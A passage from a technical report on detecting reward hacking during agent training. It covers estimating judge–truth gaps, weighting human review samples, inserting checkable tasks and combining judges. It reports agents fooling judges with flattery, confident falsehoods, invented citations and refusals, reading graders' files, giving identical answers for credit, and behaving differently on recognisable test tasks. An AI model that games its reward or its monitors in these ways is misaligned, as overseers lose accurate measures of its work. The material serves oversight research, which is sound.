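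The full detector combines this test with two others. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The researchers trained Llama-3 models on four tasks, with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as a fixed judge, and had people label 1,200 pairs of responses. The detector's headline precision was 74.2%, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong, and its headline recall was 78.6%, so it missed about a fifth of the exploitation. Another table in the paper lists 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full detector.

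The format test detected 76% of exploitation that depended on formatting but only 12–18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, which remain when the format changes. Correlation tracking detected 67–71% of these, but it needs human scores for current outputs, despite the paper's claim that the detector needs human labels only for its initial calibration.

Akter and colleagues also report that the detector warns a median of three checkpoints before people notice a decline in quality. For summarisation, correlation tracking raised its alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4. But the paper's protocol reserves checkpoints 1–5 for calibration and allows no alarms until checkpoint 6, so this evidence for early warning is weak.

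Like the rolling z-test, the correlation alarm is more likely to sound falsely the more checkpoints it tests. It sounds when the drop in correlation exceeds its calibration average by more than two standard deviations. If the noise were normal and independent, this would happen by chance at 2.3% of checkpoints, which matters little over five checkpoints but gives a 68% chance of at least one false alarm over 50. A CUSUM or e-process could control false alarms better using the same measurements.

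## Choosing which trajectories people review

Measuring the judge–truth gap on current outputs requires human labels, and people can review only a small share of what an agent produces. When the agent uses tools, reviewers may need to read its *trajectory*, the full record of its steps on a task. For the agent that summarises scientific papers, this would include its searches, the files it opened, its drafts and the final summary.

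### Estimating the gap and finding new exploits

A team that reviews trajectories to estimate the size of the gap needs a sample that represents all of the agent's current work. To discover new kinds of exploitation, the team needs as many suspicious trajectories as possible, even if they are unrepresentative. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), which compares ways of choosing test tasks for agents, also treats estimating the success rate and finding failures early as separate questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't show how probable such failures are.

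*CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products for users, separates the two aims. One researcher read some of the trajectories without a predefined scheme, noted where the agent departed from the user's request, and turned these notes into a codebook for classifying trajectories. The study then tested each suspected failure in a controlled experiment rather than relying on how often it had appeared in the review.

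### Selection rules

| Which trajectories people review | Main use | What the sample can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform random sample | An unbiased average without weights | Rare exploits |
| A set number from each topic or score band | Comparing groups, including small ones | Exploits that are rare in every group |
| Those the training judge scores highest | Exploits that already earn high rewards | Good work that the judge underrates |
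| Those on which judges disagree most | Flaws that only some of the judges have | Flaws that all the judges share |
| Those least like earlier outputs | New tricks soon after they appear | Exploits present from the start |

Earlier experiments illustrate the gaps listed in the last column. A sample of high-scoring outputs would have left out the correct answers that Yue and Vance's strict judge rejected. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the training judge and the gold judge both rewarded the invented refusals, so looking for disagreement between them would not have found these refusals. Selecting for novelty can flag harmless changes of style, since these also make outputs unlike earlier ones.

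*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, sampled responses by group. People labelled 200 responses to each of five styles of prompt. Two judges agreed with the human majority on about 91% of responses overall, but agreement among people and between people and judges was lowest for covert prompts. Sampling the same number of responses from each group gives a small category enough labels to reveal such a difference.

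### Why a targeted sample needs weights

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 trajectories at a checkpoint, and two judges disagree on 100 of them. The judge–truth gap averages 0.40 on those 100 and 0.05 on the other 900, so the overall gap is 0.085. If people review 50 trajectories from each group, the plain average of their results is 0.225, more than twice the true figure.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the trajectory's chance of selection, π:

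gap = (1/N) Σ [S(yᵢ) − Q(yᵢ)] / πᵢ, summed over the reviewed trajectories

Each reviewed trajectory in the disputed group had a 50% chance of selection, so it counts twice. Each of the others had a chance of 50 in 900, so it counts 18 times. The estimate is (50 × 2 × 0.40 + 50 × 18 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.085, which is the correct value.

The team must know each trajectory's chance of selection, and none can be zero. If a chance is very small, a single review can change the estimate a lot. For example, if a trajectory had a 0.5% chance of selection and people find a gap of 1, that review alone adds 0.2 to the estimate. Setting a minimum chance for every trajectory limits such jumps.

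*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of weighting to check a judge. The benchmark gives agents security tasks that they can complete only by breaking the rules of the engagement. An automatic check catches agents that submit the forbidden result, and a judge reads the remaining trajectories for other violations. The judge flagged 331 of these 1,213 trajectories, or 27%. An expert reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged trajectories and found violations in 36 of the flagged ones and none of the unflagged ones.

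In this half-and-half sample, 36% of the trajectories contained violations. Weighting the flagged half at 27% and the unflagged half at 73% reduces the estimate to about 20%. The same weighting raises the estimate of the judge's specificity, the share of trajectories without violations that it leaves unflagged, from 78% to 90.5%. The judge caught all 36 violations in the sample, but finding none in 50 unflagged trajectories is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6% among all unflagged trajectories. At a 6% rate, the judge would catch only about 82% of all violations.

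If nobody recorded each trajectory's chance of being selected, reweighting can't correct the sample's bias. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks, and compared two judges' verdicts with 31 human annotations. They deliberately chose mostly difficult cases to annotate, especially ones on which the judges disagreed. After they excluded unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25. They warn against treating this targeted audit as an unbiased estimate of accuracy, since the judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of all runs. People also rejected the judges' shared verdict in five of the 23 cases on which the judges agreed, and reviewing only disagreements would have missed those five.

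### Combining judge scores with human corrections

The judge has already scored every trajectory, and those scores can make the human sample go further. Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) starts with a prediction for every trajectory and corrects it with the human labels:

average quality = (1/N) Σ {f(yᵢ) + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) × [Q(yᵢ) − f(yᵢ)]}

Here f is a prediction of the human label, and R is 1 if people reviewed the trajectory and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, f is the judge's score and every trajectory has the same chance of review. The formula then reduces to the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which is the judge's average score over all trajectories plus the average of the human label minus the judge's score on the reviewed sample.

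Suppose the judge's average over 1,000 trajectories is 0.85, and people review a random 100. On those 100, the judge's average is 0.87 and the human average is 0.68, so the correction is 0.68 − 0.87 = −0.19 and the estimated quality is 0.85 − 0.19 = 0.66. The human labels alone would give 0.68, but the judge's scores suggest that the sample was slightly better than the rest. The corrected estimate is also more precise if the differences between human and judge scores vary less than the human labels. With a standard deviation of 0.25 for the labels and 0.15 for the differences, the standard error falls from about 0.025 to 0.015.

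In this simple case, the correction is also the estimate of the judge–truth gap. A better f can make both estimates more precise. For example, the team might use the labelled sample to predict human scores from the judge's score, the topic and the trajectory's length. Poor predictions make the estimates less precise but don't bias them, provided the team chose which trajectories to review at random, with known probabilities, and never used a trajectory's own label to predict its score.

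Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews an LLM judge can save. If the judge's scores explain a share R² of the variance in human ratings, the number of human reviews needed is at least 1 − R² times the number needed without a judge. When R² is 0.7, 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge scores give an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews alone. More judge scores could reduce the 65 human reviews only to 60. When R² is 0.1, the minimum is 180.

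*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with human raters is below 0.2. A correlation measured early in a training run may overstate the later correlation, because exploitation can weaken the relationship between the judge's scores and human ones. The team then needs more human reviews just as the gap between those scores is growing.

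### New labels or corrections from older ones

An alternative that seems to need less human review is to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its scores for later agents. In Jiapeng Li's study of code-writing agents, this made the estimates much less accurate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, attribute the problem to judges whose accuracy depends on the trajectory. They cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories but only 18–48% among the longest. Length may not be the only cause, but the old error rates can become wrong if an agent starts taking more steps.

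More detailed error rates help only if the old data cover the new agent's behaviour. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 groups by length, task family and use of tools. With 600 older labels, only 21% of the new trajectories belonged to groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures, and the corrected success rate had an average error of 0.188. With 4,800 labels, coverage rose to 80% and the error fell to 0.077. Human labels on a random 12% of the new trajectories, combined using AIPW, kept the error at 0.018–0.020.

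The comparison is less useful for budgeting because the paper doesn't report the number of new trajectories, so 12% could mean a few hundred labels or several thousand. The results are also semi-synthetic, so they are better evidence that the statistical problem exists than of how large it would be in a real training run.

Reviewers should not stop just because the result looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 trajectories. The intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of streams. Intervals based on an e-process, the betting method described in the previous section, did so in 99.5% of streams but were wider. The e-process guarantee assumes a frozen agent, so a team would need to restart the calculation at each checkpoint.

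### How much targeting improves an average

When failures are common, choosing which trajectories to review saves few reviews compared with sampling uniformly. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best plan takes 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the same formula, reviewing both groups at the same rate takes about 101. A poor allocation can take far more, such as 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, which gives the same precision for 195 reviews. Kim's largest saving over uniform sampling was 12.9%, in a case where the judge was excellent on one group and nearly useless on the other.

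Adaptive sampling changes the chance of review as results arrive. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes sampling an item more often when the model is less certain of its label, within a fixed budget. It mixes this rule with a constant sampling rate to guard against poor estimates of uncertainty. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) tests different mixtures on three real datasets and one synthetic one. Sampling without regard to uncertainty gave confidence intervals about as narrow as those from an equal mixture, and sometimes slightly narrower.

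Their theory shows that a constant rate is best among rules that set the rate before seeing the next item. A rule that examines each item and estimates its uncertainty well could still do better, although the experiments found no clear gain. Li had a similar result with a monitor that consulted an expensive judge more often as evidence of drift accumulated. When drift was faint, the monitor only matched a fixed budget of the same size.

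Targeting can save many more labels when errors are rare and something predicts where they are. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided items into groups and sampled more heavily within each group where a classifier was less confident. On handwritten digits, with an error rate of about 1%, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 900 random ones. But on a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by confidence alone was slightly worse than random sampling, while combining it with grouping was better.

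The digits result may be too optimistic for reward drift because it depends on the classifier having low confidence when it is wrong. Exploitation may instead lead the agent to outputs that the judge overrates with high confidence. Sampling by the judge's uncertainty would then send reviewers to the wrong trajectories.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a share p of trajectories contains an exploit, the chance that n random reviews include at least one is:

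1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 100 trajectories has a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If a filter selects a group with a prevalence of 10%, a random sample of 29 from that group is enough for a 95% chance.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every case they see. If they miss half, the effective prevalence falls to 0.5%, and 300 random reviews have only a 78% chance of finding one. The agent also produces far more outputs than people review. At 256 outputs per step, an exploit with a prevalence of 1% would appear about 256 times in 100 steps.

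However, reviewing only flagged trajectories misses exploits that the filter doesn't flag. Suppose the filter flags 5% of trajectories, a tenth of those contain the exploit, and they account for half of all cases. If 29 reviews of flagged trajectories found no exploit, they would provide almost no evidence about the other half. By contrast, finding no exploit in 300 randomly chosen trajectories would imply, with 95% confidence, that the overall prevalence is below about 1%.

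A team with 130 reviews might therefore use 100 for a random sample and 30 for suspicious trajectories. It estimates the gap from the random sample and looks for new exploits in the suspicious trajectories. Once the team understands a new exploit, it can search all the trajectories for it and have people check a random sample of the matches and non-matches.

A team that can generate new outputs can also use importance sampling, which draws outputs from a distribution where failures are more frequent, then weights them to estimate the probability of failure under the original distribution. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples drawn this way gave estimates of harmful behaviour close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

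### Reading long trajectories

Even careful reviewers find long trajectories difficult. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two people looked for the decisive mistake in 30 failed trajectories and gave exactly the same answer for only 15. One found no mistake in 11 of the 30, and the other found none in seven. A team should not expect one reading to show both whether a trajectory is bad and where it went wrong.

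Disagreements are easier to resolve when reviewers cite the step that supports their verdict. For Caldwell and colleagues' earlier calibration data, five annotators marked individual tool calls, and a trajectory counted as a violation if a majority had marked at least one call. As in *CAVEAT*, software can extract simple facts from the log, such as which pages the agent opened, leaving people to judge the agent's reasoning.

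Reviewers also need to finish reviewing the trajectories they receive. If they skip the longest ones, the recorded selection probabilities are no longer correct, and the weights can't remove the resulting bias.

The judge's verdict should stay hidden until the reviewer has decided, since seeing it could lead the reviewer to repeat the judge's mistakes. Caldwell and colleagues hid the judge's output, the automatic check's result and the model's identity from their expert. In a training run, the team should also mix early and late trajectories and hide their dates, so that reviewers don't expect the later work to be better.

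### Several raters and a final decision

A single reviewer's errors directly affect the estimated gap. The five annotators agreed unanimously on 68 of the 100 calibration trajectories, and the judge matched them on 67 of those. Of the nine trajectories that the judge flagged but the majority did not, eight had also been flagged by one or two annotators. Some apparent judge errors therefore reflect an unclear standard. Caldwell and colleagues used one expert for the later audit because of the cost of duplicating long reviews, and they acknowledge that the expert may share a bias with the task design.

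Adding a second reviewer doesn't remove mistakes that both make, for example when a wrong answer persuades them both. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated two coders who tended to fail on the same difficult items. When they treated the majority label as the truth, with ties broken at random, the estimated prevalence was nearly unbiased on average, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true prevalence only 82%, 57% and 43% of the time in the easy, realistic and hard scenarios. The majority labels also produced a large bias in the estimate of a regression slope.

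Their remedy is *adjudication*, in which an expert decides the final label for some of the audited items. The method applies the AIPW correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then using the corrected labels to correct the automatic scores. This restored the intervals' coverage to about 94–95% in all three scenarios. The method assumes the expert's decision is right, so it can't correct a bias in the expert's standard.

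Chew and Williams then varied the design in the realistic scenario, auditing 5%, 10% or 20% of items and sending an average of 10%, 25% or 50% of those to the expert, either at random or with priority for disagreements. Prioritising disagreements generally made the uncorrected coder labels more useful. The benefit peaked with a 10% audit and 10% adjudication, where using only the expert's labels gave an error 15% larger than the full method. Chew and Williams suggest auditing 10–20% of items and adjudicating 10–25% of those.

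These ranges are a starting point, because the best rates for estimating a judge–truth gap may differ. The sweep measured how much the coders' labels added to the expert's when estimating a regression slope. It did not measure which design gave the smallest error for a given cost.

The expert should also check a random sample of the cases on which the reviewers agree, since otherwise the reviewers' shared mistakes stay hidden. Suppose a team audits a random 200 of 2,000 trajectories and the two reviewers agree on 160 of them. If the expert checks 15 of those 160 at random, each one represents about 107 of the original trajectories. Reversing a single agreed verdict could then move the estimated success rate by about five percentage points. A team that suspects shared mistakes should therefore send more of the agreed cases to the expert, even though most of those reviews will change nothing.

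## Mixing in tasks whose answers can be checked

People can't review trajectories every few training steps, but software can compare a number with a known answer or run a program's unit tests at almost no cost. A team can therefore add checkable tasks to the agent's normal work and measure the judge's errors on them throughout the run. The agent that summarises scientific papers might occasionally have to report how many patients a trial enrolled. The procedure is:

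1. Collect tasks that have a known answer, a unit test or a checkable end state, such as a file that should exist when the agent finishes.
2. Mix them with the ordinary tasks, in the same format.
3. Have the training judge score the agent's outputs with its usual instructions and without the answer.
4. Run the exact check on the same outputs.
5. Compare the share that the judge passes with the share that are right.

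The third step is easy to get wrong. *VeriGraph* (2026), for example, trains data-analysis agents on both closed and open-ended tasks, but its judge receives the reference answer for the closed tasks and a different prompt for the open-ended ones. The judge's errors on the closed tasks would therefore be a poor guide to its errors on the open-ended ones.

### Measuring with the check or training on it

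If the team uses the check only to measure, its result never reaches the agent or the judge. Lyu and colleagues used a hidden answer-checker this way, running it every 10 steps.

The team could also use the check as the reward on the inserted tasks, because an exact rule can work where a model fails. In one experiment in *RLVP* (2026), a fixed rule trained the agent successfully on every seed, while a critic built from the agent's own model had no effect. The critic caught every violation that the rule caught, but its false-alarm rate of about 6% was enough to spoil the reward, and freezing the critic didn't help.

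However, an agent rewarded by the check can learn to exploit it, and the check then stops being independent evidence. Training on the check also makes the inserted tasks unrepresentative, because the agent learns to answer them correctly while it may still be learning to please the judge on other tasks. A team that wants to use checkable tasks for both training and measurement should keep a separate set for measurement.

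### The gap identity and its ceiling

Let A be the agent's accuracy on the inserted tasks, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes A × (1 − FNR) of the outputs correctly and (1 − A) × FPR wrongly. Subtracting A from the total gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR

The gap can't exceed 1 − A, because the false-positive rate is at most 1 and the false-negative rate is at least 0. It equals 1 − A only if the judge accepts every answer. For a judge that gives scores between 0 and 1, the same formula holds with the average score of wrong answers in place of FPR and 1 minus the average score of right answers in place of FNR.

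Suppose the agent solves 120 of 200 inserted tasks. The judge accepts 108 of the 120 right answers and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so it accepts 132 answers in total, or 66%. The first row below shows this case, and the others show two later checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Judge's pass rate | Gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
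| Step 500 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

By step 1,000 the gap is back to its starting value because the agent gives fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepts 70% of them. The gap may also be zero only because the two kinds of error cancel out. The team should therefore plot accuracy and both error rates as well as the gap.

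### Self-play against a hidden answer check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a hidden check to study self-play, in which one model both writes and judges answers. The main experiment trained the small model Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without the answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The hidden check, which played no part in training, measured exact-match accuracy on 1,319 separate test questions.

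Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between the two grew from 0.51 to 0.74, close to the ceiling of 0.80. Most of the final gap therefore existed before training, and drift accounted for the other 0.23.

Most of the drift came from the agent exploiting the judge, though some could have come from changes in the judge, since the two were the same model. On a subset of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the starting judge accepted 65% of the agent's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter and cleanly laid out, but they contained arithmetic errors and didn't rely on a formatting trick.

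As a control, Zhou repeated the training with exact match as the reward. The gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. In the same comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 0.14 but left accuracy about the same. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from the training algorithm.

The gap was much smaller where the agent was usually right:

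| Agent and task | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning allowed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | Not reported |

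In the third row, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but there were too few of them to produce a large gap. That row comes from a single run.

Zhou deliberately lowered accuracy in the first two rows by turning off the model's reasoning mode and telling it to return only a final answer and a trace. The task and the judge stayed the same. The gap of 0.74 shows what can happen when an agent is wrong most of the time, which also occurs naturally on hard tasks. It doesn't predict the gap in ordinary training on GSM8K, where a developer would normally let the model reason. In an experiment that involved selection but no training, Zhou gave Qwen3-1.7B recent programming problems, allowed it to reason, and had it pick the best of 16 programs it had written. The gap grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the one it picked, while the share passing the unit tests rose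 only from 27% to 29%.

Exploitation also didn't occur in every run. When Zhou repeated self-play with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and stayed about level in the other two. Zhou found that making the judge answer first largely solved the problem, but requiring several judges to agree did not.

### A frozen judge that stayed close to the truth

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) reached a more encouraging result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge, a model with about 27 billion parameters, reads a mathematics solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze the judge. They trained the agent, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on 5,584 problems with the judge's probability as its only reward. They also checked every training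 output against an answer key, but these checks did not affect the reward.

Across 25,600 outputs from the changing agent, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the agent's true accuracy. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly the same as the 76.9% the agent reached when its rewards came from the answer key. An agent trained on random rewards reached only 72.8%.

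One possible explanation is that the ceiling was lower, because this agent was right more often than Zhou's. A second experiment suggests that this wasn't the only reason. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the agent for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The judge became overconfident, with an average probability of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17, but the gap of 0.11 was far below the ceiling of 0.83. The judge accepted only 9–10% of wrong answers throughout, compared with 65% at the start of Zhou's main experiment.

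Zhou proposes multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by 1 − A to rank set-ups by risk before training. The product is about 0.51 for Zhou's main experiment and 0.08 for the hard problems here. A large gap requires both low accuracy and a judge that accepts many of the wrong answers, or comes to accept them as the agent changes.

Several other differences between the studies could have mattered. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times the size of the agent, whereas Zhou's agent judged itself. A larger judge alone may not be enough, since a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers from Zhou's trained 4-billion-parameter agent. Agnihotri and Kapoor also calibrated their judge with labels, let the agent reason and used a different training algorithm. Their judge has a specially trained output layer, but the gap also didn't widen with a conventional judge built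 on the same 27-billion-parameter model and calibrated with the same labels. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's encouraging result comes from a single seed on mathematics. They say much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak agent.

### Do the errors carry over to open-ended work?

Inserted tasks help with essays and research reports only if the judge's errors on the tasks predict its errors on the essays and reports. The available evidence gives limited support for this. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied their mathematics calibration to four other subjects, the judge's probabilities became more accurate in all four. They were still poor on code, where only 74% of the answers that the judge had rated above 0.9 (before calibration) were right. The same procedure made the conventional judge's probabilities less accurate in all four.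 All of these subjects have checkable answers, so the test didn't cover open-ended work.

The ranking of judges can also reverse from one task to another. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was better than a conventional reward model at recognising correct answers, but worse on two benchmarks that ask which of several responses is preferable. In Zhou's study, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of wrong GSM8K answers before self-play. On code, it accepted no wrong answers under a strict prompt and 92% of them under a more balanced one.

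Some errors on open-ended work have no equivalent in a task with a single numerical answer. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a judge that gave full credit for several relevant examples when the rubric required at least three distinct ones, each explained. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in leading models' verdicts on detailed criteria for research reports and code. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that programmatic checks are often weak or don't exist for other qualities, such as the coherence of a long text or whether a refusal was appropriate.

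A widening gap on checkable tasks is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a stable gap is only weak reassurance about other tasks. A team can test how well the checkable tasks represent the rest of its own run by comparing their gap with the gap from random human reviews at several checkpoints. If the two gaps don't move together, the team shouldn't use one to estimate the other.

### Matching difficulty and style

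Statistics about a judge depend on the outputs it scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a judge gets 0.52 on a common reliability measure. A scorer that made no errors would get the same value, because the set of responses largely determines it.

The difficulty of the inserted tasks matters most, because a team that inserted only easy questions could miss exploitation on its harder ordinary tasks. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation on hard problems, which the starting model solved 17% of the time, compared with 76% for the easy problems.

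Tasks also become easier as the agent improves, leaving fewer wrong answers to test the judge on. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps training tasks that the agent initially solves 10–90% of the time and favours those near 50%. A similar rule would keep both right and wrong answers in the measurement set, but the team would need to overlap the old and new tasks, as it does when it replaces items in an alarm set.

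The style of the inserted tasks matters because an agent can learn to behave differently on tasks it can recognise, even without any intention to deceive. If every inserted task asks for a number in a box and no ordinary task does, the agent can learn to do careful arithmetic when asked for a box and to write persuasively everywhere else. To check whether the inserted tasks are recognisable, the team can train a simple classifier to tell their prompts from ordinary ones. If the classifier does far better than chance, the agent could probably learn the distinction too.

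If the judge uses a rubric, the team can add a checkable criterion to an ordinary task instead of using separate prompts. For example, when the agent summarizes a study, the judge marks whether the summary gives the correct number of patients, and software checks the same fact. The agent can't tell from the prompt that it is being tested, but the comparison between the judge and the software covers only that one criterion.

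### When the checker is wrong

Exact checks can also make mistakes. Lyu and colleagues' answer-checker matched a human audit on 195 of 200 responses, and in all five disagreements it had rejected a correct answer that was not in a box. Checks on computer tasks are less reliable. When experts reviewed 160 trajectories, Lv and colleagues' automatically written checkers agreed with them on 82.5%. The checkers passed 11 of the 43 failures and rejected 17 of the 117 successes.

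In that sample, the checkers' mistakes partly cancel, and they pass 111 trajectories instead of 117. This understates accuracy by about 0.04 and overstates the judge–truth gap by the same amount. The error changes with accuracy, so subtracting the starting gap doesn't remove it. With the same error rates, the checkers would overstate accuracy by about 0.14 for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time. If that agent improved to 73%, the measured gap would widen by 0.17 even if the true gap stayed constant.

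Checkers can also become outdated. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rule can stop working when an application changes or when the correct answer does, as when a company appoints a new chief executive. The paper also compares a judge with rule-based checks on about 1,000 trajectories. The two disagreed on 71, and human reviewers who didn't know which verdict was which sided with the judge more often than with the rule. Counting every disagreement as a judge error would have overstated the judge's error rate.

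People should therefore review a random sample of the checker's verdicts, including those that match the judge's. If the check also supplies rewards, the team needs to look for agents exploiting it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days across 147 training environments. The auditors searched for agents that had read the grader's files, and for large clusters of identical scores, which often meant that agents could earn credit by giving the same answer to every task. They also reconstructed the three best sessions in each environment to see what the agent had actually done.

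### How many tasks to insert

For a pass-or-fail judge and n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

1.96 × √{[(1 − A) × FPR + A × FNR − gap²] / n}

With the starting figures from the worked case, about 270 tasks give a margin of ±0.05, and about 1,700 give ±0.02. Zhou's smaller audits used 128 questions, for a margin of about ±0.08 if the gap is as large as in the main experiment. Those 128 questions were also easier than the full test set, with a starting accuracy of 0.31 instead of 0.21.

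Measuring the false-positive rate takes more tasks because only wrong answers count towards it. Estimating a rate of 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 wrong answers. An agent with 60% accuracy produces that many in about 800 tasks, but one with 95% accuracy needs about 6,500.

If inserted tasks make up 5% of a run with 256 outputs per step, the team collects about 13 results per step and reaches 270 in 21 steps. But GRPO samples several outputs for each prompt, and these tend to succeed or fail together. If each prompt had eight outputs that always gave the same result, the margin of error would be 2.8 times as wide, so it is safer to count prompts than outputs. Lv and colleagues generated their tasks for about $1 each, so 800 would cost about $800, plus the experts' time to check a sample.

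## Judge ensembles and judges that solve the task first

Inserted tasks can show how often a judge accepts wrong answers. To try to reduce these errors, a team can combine several judges into one reward, hoping that each catches mistakes the others miss. It can also have the judge work out its own answer before assessing the agent's.

### Combining judges into one reward

Teams usually combine the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or taking the mean and subtracting a penalty for disagreement, typically λ times the variance of the scores. With pass-or-fail judges, taking the lowest score means an output passes only if every judge accepts it. The table applies each rule to three invented summaries, with λ = 1.

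| Summary | Three judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exploits two judges | 0.95, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Exploits all three | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean ranks the second summary above the sound one, even though one judge rejected the second. The minimum and the penalty both correct this. No rule helps with the third summary, because all three judges overrate it equally.

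### What independent errors are worth

Suppose each of three judges accepts 40% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same bad output 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, requiring all three to accept still lets through 40% of bad outputs, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall in between. Suppose half of the bad outputs look convincing, and each judge accepts 70% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge still accepts 40% overall, but the panel accepts (0.7³ + 0.1³)/2, or about 17%. If training leads the agent to produce only convincing bad outputs, the panel accepts about 34% of them, although no judge has changed.

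Requiring unanimous approval also rejects more good work. If each of three judges accepts 90% of good outputs and their errors are independent, only 73% of good outputs pass all three.

For averaged scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the corresponding formula. If each of k judges has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is:

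σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

Averaging the scores of k judges whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ gives the same error variance as averaging k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges. With a correlation of 0.4, three judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges can be equivalent to more than 2.5.

### From seed ensembles to later training runs

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy experiment with five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score eventually fell if they ranked answers by the proxies' mean score, but not if they used the minimum score or penalized disagreement. In reinforcement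 learning, those last two rules reduced exploitation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They compared ensembles of five separately pretrained judges with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting agent's 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87% with shared pretraining and 85% with a single judge.

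Even the more diverse ensembles had weaknesses that their members shared. The share of an assistant's answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. With a reward for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way to outputs unlike their training data, so their scores did not reveal uncertainty.

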